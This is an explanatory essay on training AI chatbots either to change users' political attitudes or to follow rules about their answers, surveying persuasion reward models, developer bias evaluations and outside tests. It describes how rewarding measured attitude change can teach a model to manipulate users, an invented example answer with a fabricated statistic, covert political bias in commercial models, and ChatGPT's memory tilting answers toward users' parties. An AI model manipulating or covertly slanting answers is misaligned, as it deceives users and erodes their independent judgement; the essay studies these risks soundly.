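# Attitude targets and output norms for AI: changing what users feel or governing what models say

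## How does aiming at users' attitudes differ from setting rules for a model's answers?

A company that builds an AI chatbot can state what it wants from the chatbot's political conversations in two ways. An attitude target is a goal stated as a change in what users believe or feel, whatever the model writes to bring it about. An example is "People who talk with our chatbot should come away less hostile to the other party." An output norm is a rule about the content or manner of the model's answers, such as "The chatbot should treat opposing political views with equal care," and anyone can check it by reading the answers. A developer worried about a divided country might adopt either or both. But they require different measurements, and training a model on one measurement rather than the other can lead to very different behavior.

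### Rewards and proxies

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour with further training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

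In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which of the two a person would prefer (Stray, 2025, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*). The reward model can then score answers that no person has rated.

A reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. Training to increase the reward improves what the designer cares about only as long as the two remain correlated. Goodhart's law is that a measure people optimise hard tends to stop measuring what they wanted. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on designing social media feeds and similar systems to build trust across political divides, gives an example. A platform might reward posts that win approval from people who normally disagree. Puppy videos win that approval easily, but promoting them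 may do nothing for political discussion.

### Putting a number on hostility

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) defines partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviours towards a political out-group, which in the United States usually means supporters of the opposing party. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other. Both concern feelings about people, whereas issue polarization is disagreement about policies such as abortion or gun control. Two neighbours can come to like each other better while disagreeing about guns as much as they did last year.

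Researchers usually measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Jia and colleagues told their participants that ratings above 50 mean feeling favourable and warm, ratings below 50 mean not feeling favourable, and 50 means feeling neither particularly warm nor cold. Their American participants rated the other party at about 25 on average.

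Researchers measure affective polarization by asking people to rate their feelings toward each party and subtracting one rating from the other. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found an average gap of 47.5 points among 1,983 Democrats and Republicans before any treatment. Each participant then had a short conversation with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant chose. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, the gap shrank by 5.29 points for those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party, mostly because they warmed to that party (by 4.27 points). It also shrank by 3.12 points for those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, mostly because they came to like their own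 party less.

So a falling gap does not by itself mean that anyone feels better about their opponents. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, avoid this problem by using only warmth towards the other party as their outcome. The choice of outcome matters much more when a model is rewarded for improving it than it does in a survey experiment.

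### Two formulas

Written as a reward, an output norm is a function of text:

> output reward = a grader's score of (the user's question, the model's answer)

The grader may be a person or another model with a written rubric. To check answers against a rule about balance, the grader will often need two questions and two answers in order to compare how the model treats each side.

An attitude target aimed at affective polarization is a function of survey responses:

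> attitude reward = (own-party warmth − other-party warmth, before the conversation) − (own-party warmth − other-party warmth, after it)

A Democrat might rate Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 before talking with the chatbot, a gap of 55. If she rates them 79 and 30 afterwards, the gap falls to 49 and the reward is 6. The gap and reward are the same if she rates them 74 and 25, although she likes Republicans no better than before.

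The attitude formula has no term for the model's answer, which affects the reward only through its effect on the user. A true answer and a false one therefore get the same reward if they produce the same ratings. The output formula, by contrast, leaves out the user's reaction.

### One question about gun control

Real designs do not all sit neatly at one of these two ends. Suppose the same Democrat asks a chatbot why anyone would oppose a ban on assault-style rifles, and suppose the model could give either of two answers. Call one the briefing: it sets out the best arguments for and against a ban, with the evidence for each. Call the other the portrait: it describes a likeable Republican hunter who wants much the same things as the user, skips most of the arguments, and throws in an invented statistic about how many Republicans agree with her. (The example is made up, and so are its numbers.)

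The simplest design is a rule that the developer values for its own sake, such as honesty or balance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wants Claude to be even-handed, meaning that Claude should treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. During training, reinforcement learning rewards responses that more closely match a list of written character traits. Under one trait, the model should offer information and different perspectives instead of its own opinion on topics such as gun control.

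Anthropic tests the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains a request from one political side and the matching request from the other. A grader model compares the two answers for even-handedness, checks whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and counts refusals. For gun control, the grader might get one essay in favour of a ban and one against, and mark the model down if the essay against was only three bullet points. The briefing should do well under such a rule and the portrait badly. None of the three measures checks facts, so the invented statistic could go undetected unless the developer tests accuracy separately. The test also covers only single answers to single prompts, and it doesn't measure whether the Democrat came away with a kinder view of Republicans or a different view of rifles.

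Some of Anthropic's traits mention effects on people. One is to avoid rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views". This is still an output norm, because the training rewards responses for matching the trait, without surveying anyone. But whoever applies it has to guess from the text alone how a response might affect people, so output norms can involve more psychology than the definition suggests.

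A developer can also choose a rule because tests show that it changes attitudes. When Lira Luttges and colleagues coded the conversations in their experiments, they found that information, more than friendliness, distinguished the chatbots representing the other party from the control chatbots. A developer who wanted to reduce animosity might therefore write a rule that when users ask about the other party's position, the model should tell them accurately what its supporters think. Jia and colleagues took a similar approach to social media. They turned survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ratings of posts, then tested in experiments whether feeds sorted by those ratings lowered animosity.

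In daily operation, a rule chosen for its effect on attitudes works the same way as one the developer values for itself, because the grader gets the question and the answer and scores the answer. But if next year's experiment found that accurate information about Republicans doesn't make Democrats any warmer toward them, the developer would have reason to drop a rule chosen for that effect and no reason to drop one chosen for honesty. The experiment's results also may not carry over to the conversation being graded. The study measured warmth after conversations about environmental policy, and the grader has no way to detect whether gun owners are a harder case. *Bridging Systems* distinguishes causal signals, which are known to contribute to better relations, from heuristic ones, which designers only think do so. It expects most signals in practice to be heuristic, because working out the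 causal effect of every item is impractical.

A reward based on *predicted* attitude change scores each reply by how far it is expected to shift the user's attitude. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built such a system to find out how persuasive AI can get. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade British adults on political issues. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model predicted how far each would shift the person's belief, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest prediction. On open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points on average. They used the predictions to select replies rather than to retrain the chatbot, and they targeted opinions on issues rather than warmth towards a party, but the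 same kind of score could serve as a training reward for changing either attitude.

*ToMAP* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a persuader model, rewarding it for shifting a simulated listener's attitude, so the reward can rise without any person changing their mind.

In the gun-control case, a predictor of warmth would estimate how many degrees the briefing and the portrait are each worth. Like a grader for balance, it processes the text, but only for clues about the effect. If portraits of likeable hunters preceded warm ratings in its training data, the portrait scores higher despite its invented statistic. The portrait can also score higher because the predictor overestimates its effect on this user, and the error goes uncorrected because nobody asks her how she feels.

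In an interview with Hendrix (2021) for *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray guessed that work on polarization might eventually lead to models that predict the polarizing effect of particular items on particular people and then optimise for it. He called this "kind of a scary thought". He also said that trying to influence people is not illegitimate in itself, and gave education and public health as examples.

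The last step is to reward *measured* attitude change, where the system asks the user for thermometer ratings before and after the conversation and applies the attitude formula directly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experiment that gave human persuaders a similar incentive. Participants could send a partner up to ten messages, and they earned one dollar for every twenty percentage points by which the partner's support for a proposition moved in the assigned direction, up to five dollars. Here, a model takes the persuader's role and receives a training reward instead of money. If the Democrat's gap falls by 2 points after the briefing and by 6 after the portrait, and other users react alike, training will favour portraits. Such a reward can teach a model to manipulate users, partly because the ratings do not show why attitudes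 changed.

Stray (2025) makes a similar argument against a goal that sounds much more modest, a chatbot that influences nobody's vote. A developer could feed measured shifts in voting intention back into training and aim for zero change, which is also an attitude target. That training would reward the model for hiding a good argument from a user who might find it persuasive.

Measured attitude change can be used in training without being the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues also used survey results to identify the most persuasive conversations in an earlier experiment, then fine-tuned models to imitate examples drawn from them. The gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

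### Surveys that are not attitude targets

An output norm can rely on a survey if the questions are about the model's answer. Stray (2025) proposes that on controversial questions a model should give the answer that the largest possible share of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that share equal across sides. For a rifle ban, this means showing a draft to supporters and opponents and asking whether it represents them fairly. This is an output norm rather than an attitude target because respondents judge the text and are not asked how they now feel about Republicans.

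A developer may also measure attitudes without using them in training. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) recommends continuously monitoring polarization with measures such as the feeling thermometer, first of all to evaluate product features. Adding the measure to the algorithm's objective is presented as a further possible use. Researchers also measure attitudes when they compare models that have already been trained. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports attitude change in people who talked with models trained by different methods. One of those methods trains a model to favour one response over another, and the paper raises the possibility that this objective does not directly optimise the attitude change measured in the experiment.

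For the gun-control chatbot, monitoring might mean training on balance alone and surveying a sample of users every month, so the company would at least know if they were growing more hostile. The line between monitoring attitudes and optimizing for them is blurry, however. *Bridging Systems* notes that developers use metrics both to monitor a system and to guide its development, for instance by testing two versions against each other. A company that builds ten balanced models and always releases the one whose users report the most warmth is selecting for warmth. The process is slow and people make the choices, but after enough releases the result could resemble a weak attitude reward.

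### Reading an answer and estimating an effect

In practice, the two approaches differ most in what it takes to check whether the model is doing what the developer wanted. With an output norm, a critic can compare the essay for the ban with the essay against it and point to a missing argument. People will still disagree about whether the essays show bias, but they can all examine the same evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In a similar comparison, it found that human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time, while its main grader model agreed with two other models at least 92% of the time.

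An attitude effect is the difference between how the Democrat feels after the conversation and how she would have felt at the same moment without it. The transcript doesn't show this difference, and nobody can observe how she would have felt. Her earlier rating is a poor substitute, because people may answer differently the second time after guessing what the researchers hope for, or because any pleasant ten minutes would have improved their mood. Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to the conversation or to a comparison group that does something else, then comparing the groups' averages.

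Lira Luttges and colleagues ran it both ways. In one study, 500 partisans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot representing the other party, and their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points. There was no comparison group, so on its own the study cannot tell the effect of meeting the other side's views from the effect of a polite chat. In the next, 679 Democrats either talked with a chatbot representing a Republican, debated cats against dogs with a chatbot that had no politics, or played the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees respectively. That result is much harder to explain away, since the cats-and-dogs group had a chat too. (The difference of about 12 points should not be set against the earlier 4.3 as if the control had tripled the effect. The second study included only Democrats and gave them different instructions.)

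The answer also depends on which comparison the researchers pick. Kim and colleagues used an agreeable chatbot from the participant's own party as the comparison, and their numbers might have been different if they had used silence or a video game. The feeds that Jia and colleagues sorted to reduce animosity did better than a feed sorted by engagement but no better than one in chronological order. An effect can also be too small to detect in a single conversation, so measuring it takes many people. In the three-group study, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of around 20 points, while a ten-day experiment on the platform X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found a shift of only two points.

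Training on before-and-after ratings is still possible. If everybody answers three points warmer the second time, the briefing and the portrait both gain three points, and training responds to the difference between them. Random noise also averages out with enough users, but distortion caused by the answer itself does not. Kim and colleagues could argue that their results were unlikely to come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, because all participants did the same task and would have had to guess which kind of chatbot was supposed to work. Training a model offers no such safeguard. An answer that makes it obvious which rating would please the developer may get a higher rating for that reason alone, and it would be rewarded as if it had changed the user's attitude.

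## What rules do developers set for political answers, and are they met?

An output norm starts as a few sentences in a company document. The company then has to turn those sentences into rewards or instructions for the model, and someone has to score the model's answers. A model that does well on its developer's test can still do badly on a different test run by a newspaper.

### Anthropic's traits and constitution

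Anthropic lists six behaviors it wants from Claude in political conversations. Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should be accurate and thorough on any topic, and it should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally avoid trying to persuade people who haven't asked it to. When asked for the best case for a view, it should usually be able to pass the ideological Turing test, which means describing the view in a way that people who hold it would recognize and support.

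Anthropic puts these wishes into a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. It also uses the training on written character traits described earlier. Other companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow the list. They can configure the model to reflect their own perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy.

A grader can check most of the traits by reading the answer, such as whether an answer about abortion takes a side. The trait against rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views" is harder to check, because the grader has to guess how readers would react. It also covers rhetoric that could sow division, so anyone applying it strictly needs a theory of what divides people, much as a developer with an attitude target does. "Unduly" implies that some influence is fine. An accurate answer about crime rates may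 well change someone's mind about gun control, and it would be odd to forbid it for that reason.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, comes closer to defining undue influence. Its non-manipulation clause allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. It also allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant, but prohibits bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. The clause limits the methods Claude may use, regardless of how far they move a user's opinion.

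A second clause forbids deception, including deception by selective emphasis or technically true statements. A third is about epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Under it, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking.

The portrait in the gun-control example answers a question about rifles by describing a likeable Republican hunter. Its invented statistic plainly breaks the rules, and leaving out most of the arguments probably counts as selective emphasis. The hunter is harder to judge, because describing him is an appeal to emotion, and people could reasonably disagree about whether he is relevant to a question about why anyone would oppose a ban.

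Anthropic still expects Claude to say that some claims are false. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't express the speaker's own view. So if a user asks for a one-sided essay against a rifle ban, Claude can write it without lying.

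The autonomy clause is meant to protect society as well as individual users. Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them all toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and Anthropic worries about people's views becoming too alike. Although this concern is about the public as a whole, Claude has to apply the clause one reply at a time.

Anthropic also says that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Giving up those advantages is a real drawback for an output norm. A critic can show that one essay is shorter than another, but would find it much harder to show from a transcript that a model tried to create a false impression.

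### OpenAI drops "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The first draft, released with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default behavior "Don't try to change anyone's mind," under which the model should aim to inform, not influence. In OpenAI's example, a user says that the Earth is flat, and the model mentions the scientific consensus that it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade. OpenAI preferred this to a reply that called the flat Earth a misconception at odds with well-established evidence.

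This rule covered attempts to change minds, so it differs from the zero-change target that Stray warns against, where training punishes any measured shift. But the example still leans toward that target, because the preferred model stops arguing when a correct argument is most needed. OpenAI seems to have seen this problem, since it specifically asked for feedback on this principle and mentioned the risk of reinforcing misinformation.

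The rule had changed by the following February. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a section called "Seek the truth together," under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda, be objective by default, clarify assumptions, and give critical feedback when appropriate. A model can now correct the flat-Earther, as long as it does so because his claim is false. On a natural reading, a model that brings up likeable hunters because its developer wants a less hostile country has an agenda, and the kind motive doesn't obviously excuse it.

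OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want models to autonomously pursue its goal of benefiting humanity. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

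A ChatGPT model therefore shouldn't decide by itself that Americans ought to like each other more and shade its answers accordingly. That leaves open whether the company could tell it to. A separate commitment closes part of the gap: in its own products, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally. Developers and users can override objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction, so that the model's stance doesn't drift because of the mood of a conversation. (Whether companies are entitled to write such rules for everybody is a further question.)

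OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules, can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with them, and can never cover every situation users come up with. The company usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead.

### Turning a rule into a score

Anthropic's test with paired prompts covers nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Anthropic scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, and its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 95% and 94%. It described the differences among these four as very small. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89% and Meta's Llama 4 got 66%. The following spring, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because so many scores are close together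 near the top, the test can identify a model that does badly but isn't much help in deciding which of the good ones is best.

The results on the other two measures are less clear-cut. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, the highest rates in the comparison. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want opposing arguments in every paragraph. But it means that a model can be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays. The Democrat gets a strong case for the ban and her Republican neighbor gets a strong case against it, but neither sees the other's essay.

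The companies' models also weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, which contains the instructions on political balance, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still scored highest, but GPT-5 might have scored differently in ChatGPT.

A more obvious worry is that the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models being tested. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5 on a subsample of 250 prompts and found broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' even-handedness scores for the models. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic checked those cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, an answer might only say that the issue was complex and that people disagreed.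 Claude marked such pairs down. Both graders had the same instructions, so even a fairly detailed rubric leaves room for different interpretations of equal treatment.

Anthropic lists other limits. The prompts are mostly about American politics, and every topic counts equally however much the public cares about it. The test's difficulty also depends on what it measures. Hardly any model would pass if both answers had to put "although" in the same place. A test that only compared lengths would not detect that one essay was worded far more persuasively than the other.

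OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer by itself. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization," and the charged conservative one calls migration an invasion and asks for the military. A version of GPT-5 then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

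- dismissing the user's viewpoint as illegitimate
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The second item covers a problem that a comparison of pairs can miss, because a chatbot that inflamed Democrats and Republicans equally could still score very well on even-handedness.

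On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in nearly 1% of political answers. The evaluation also excludes behavior tied to web search. This matters for elections because Anthropic's models searched the web more than 90% of the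 time when the company asked them about the 2026 midterms.

### Letting both sides grade the answer

Both companies have a language model do the grading, following instructions that the company wrote. In Stray's survey method, described earlier, the people whose views are at stake do the grading. He calls this method maximum equal approval.

For the rifle ban, the developer would generate several candidate answers and ask supporters and opponents whether each one fairly represents their view, among others. Stray stresses the wording, because asking people whether this is the answer they want would invite them to vote for their own side. Here are some invented results:

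| Candidate answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a ban and gives the objections one line | 84% | 22% |
| Calls the issue complex and stops there | 31% | 31% |
| Sets out each side's best arguments and evidence | 63% | 63% |

The developer rejects the first answer because the two sides approve of it at such different rates, even though supporters like it best. The other two answers treat the sides equally, so the developer picks the last one, which has higher approval. People don't have to agree about rifles, only that the answer gave their side a fair hearing.

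Real surveys won't produce exact ties, and Stray's wording leaves some doubt about how to judge unequal results. He asks for the same percentage on each side, but he also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Suppose another answer got 70% approval from supporters and 65% from opponents. It fails a strict test of equality, but more people in each group approve of it than of the winner in the table, so rejecting it would seem perverse.

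Stray defends the method by arguing that people who disagree deserve equal respect, whether or not their opinions are equally good. He also thinks accurate answers will tend to win, since a side that notices missing evidence will withhold its approval. This seems right for errors that somebody notices, but an answer that repeats a false belief both sides share could still be approved.

Surveying people about every question isn't practical, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. The predictions would again be a proxy for people's actual judgments, and training could favor phrases that sound fair over answers that are fair. Even the best answers may get little approval on very divisive topics, where people see bias even in careful reporting (the hostile media effect). Stray guesses that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval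 from only 20% of each side.

Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides, and that choice can change the recommended answer even if the facts about rifles and everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose a third group, gun owners who want licensing instead of a ban, also takes the survey, and only 18% of them approve of the winning answer because it never mentions licensing. A longer answer that gets 55% approval from all three groups would then look better.

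Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps those that affect many people. He suspects that a survey can handle only three to five groups. He would also let the list depend on context. Most answers about the shape of the Earth can skip the flat-Earth case, but he would include its best arguments when the user is a flat-Earther, hoping that the user finds the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. He admits that choosing the groups may be the hardest part of the scheme and that it is open to attack, for example by someone who plants material in the training data to make a fringe position look popular.

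### What outside testers found

Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to each of several companies' models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, with no personalization and a limit of 30 words per answer. He marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies this model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but more often gave wholly left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing site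 Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

Taken at face value, the result for GPT-5.5 is very hard to reconcile with objectivity by default. OpenAI told Schaul that it couldn't replicate the findings. Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers either. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context.

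The point about limited space has some merit, since a model limited to 30 words may state a conclusion that it would qualify in a longer answer. But 30 words is enough for one argument on each side, as Gemini's answers show. Schaul also asked every question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable, so the slant didn't come from a single unusual run. The test is probably best read as evidence of what a model keeps when it can't include everything.

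Schaul took his questions from research at Stanford and Dartmouth in which 10,000 Americans judged answers from older models. Harrison (2025) reported that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, and that many models could be prompted to answer more neutrally. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

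A two-sided answer can still be strange. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against, while no other model made a case for conquest. Anthropic's rule calls for several perspectives where there is no moral consensus, so a model following it might reasonably leave out the case for conquest. Under Stray's method, whether to include that case would depend on how many people favor conquest.

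Answers can also break these rules through factual errors or poor sourcing. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the firm Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right, while the Post found Grok more often on the left, so the direction of a model's slant evidently depends on what the testers ask and how they score the answers.

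A chatbot can also avoid showing a slant by declining to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving political quizzes to seven chatbots. Most had safeguards that were easy to get around, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Claude's refusals fit Anthropic's rule against sharing opinions on divisive topics, although Anthropic's own evaluation counts refusals as a sign of bias.

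All these tests treat a chatbot as if it gave everyone the same answers. But ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations, which may contain hints about the user's politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study of whether memory affects the answers. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two language models from different companies then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans), without information about which answers had used memory.

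The repeats are needed because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers measured the difference in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the difference between two answers given under the same setting. This left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In one example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democrat.

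Most users saw nothing so dramatic. According to a longer account from CITP, the Princeton technology-policy center that hosts the project, 19% of answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party than those without it, and 14% were at least a point further away. The shift among Republicans wasn't statistically clear on its own. Memory didn't change the political lean of the sources cited or the tone toward each candidate, so the researchers suspect a difference in emphasis. One sign of this, measured without an AI judge, is that turning memory on cut the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%.

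The researchers call their results preliminary, and the average effect is small. But these users hadn't asked for a partisan answer, so this is still the kind of drift that the rules OpenAI described in 2026 are meant to prevent. A test that sends prompts from a blank account would not detect it. Neither would a test that averages over all users, because answers to Democrats moved left and answers to Republicans moved right, and the two shifts largely cancel out.

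### Training away covert bias

A model can break a rule about balance without saying anything a reader would object to. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. They asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity and got a long list of harms. When they asked for the same about Islam, the model declined to write a blanket attack and instead criticized particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. Each answer is defensible by itself, and the slant is visible only when the two are compared. Phan and colleagues call such differences manipulation, but they measured them in the text and didn't test whether they changed anybody's mind.

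They score models on two measures. For sentiment consistency, a judge model compares a pair of answers for uneven rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking. For helpfulness consistency, a judge rates how directly and substantively each answer helps. They use both because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that hedges about everything has balanced rhetoric but gives useless answers, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user suggests is helpful but gives slanted answers to both sides.

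The training method gives the model rewards for both qualities. For each topic in the sentiment half, Phan and colleagues first generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as reference points. A judge places the model's new answer on a scale between them, and the midpoint earns the most. The judge also rates helpfulness, and the two scores multiply:

> reward = balance score × helpfulness score

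Suppose (with invented numbers) that a vague answer scores 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a useful but slanted answer scores 0.4 for balance and 1 for helpfulness. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.4, while a useful, balanced answer gets 1. If the scores were added instead, the vague answer would get 1.1 out of a possible 2, more than half the maximum reward, despite saying very little.

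Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts and compared it with larger commercial systems. The final scoring used a different judge model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen3-14B had merely learned to satisfy the training judge. They also tested it on Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, which they hadn't used in training.

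| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 score close to the maximum on Anthropic's test but are mediocre on sentiment consistency, so a model can score above 90% for even-handedness and still use uneven rhetoric. Grok 4.3's score of 53% is surprising because Anthropic gave Grok 4 96%. The newer model may be less even-handed, or the two teams may have set up the test differently.

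The trained model's lead is impressive, but that model was trained on very similar measures and the commercial models presumably weren't. The name "helpfulness consistency" also overstates what is measured. The score is an average over single answers, so a model that helps fully with every left-wing request and only partly with every right-wing one gets the same score as a model that spreads full and partial help evenly across both.

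Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's system prompt on Claude models as a cheaper alternative to training. Sentiment consistency rose, and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount. This may be due as much to the rules as to the models. The helpfulness judge marks answers down for hedging, and presenting both sides without resolution is one of the shortcuts that Phan and colleagues want to block. But on a contested question, presenting several perspectives is close to what Anthropic asks for and what Stray expects both sides to approve, so a developer can't meet every published idea of a fair political answer at once.

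Rewarding the midpoint also has problems. If the left-leaning reference answer is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint is off-center, and the model learns to treat an off-center position as balanced. After training, Qwen3-14B's choices between policy proposals also became more centrist, although the method was meant to change its rhetoric. Phan and colleagues note that the middle position on an issue isn't necessarily the one people would agree on. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and recommends policy.

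## Can AI systems reduce partisan animosity, and does that help democracy?

Anthropic and OpenAI grade what their models write about politics, but neither company's test measures whether users become less hostile to the other party. Other researchers have measured that, first with the algorithms that rank social media feeds and later with chatbots. Several of their experiments lowered partisan animosity, usually by a few degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. Researchers have had a much harder time showing that warmer feelings help democracy.

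### Scoring posts instead of people

Social media ranking algorithms mostly predict engagement, meaning clicks, likes and comments, because companies record these but have almost no data on whether a post made someone angrier at Republicans. In 2023, Jia and colleagues proposed adding a political goal to the ranking through what they called a societal objective function. Social scientists had long needed survey questions and coding guides precise enough that different people would apply them the same way. Jia and colleagues reasoned that instructions this precise might also work as prompts for a language model.

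They took eight measures from the research behind *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- approval of violence against the other party
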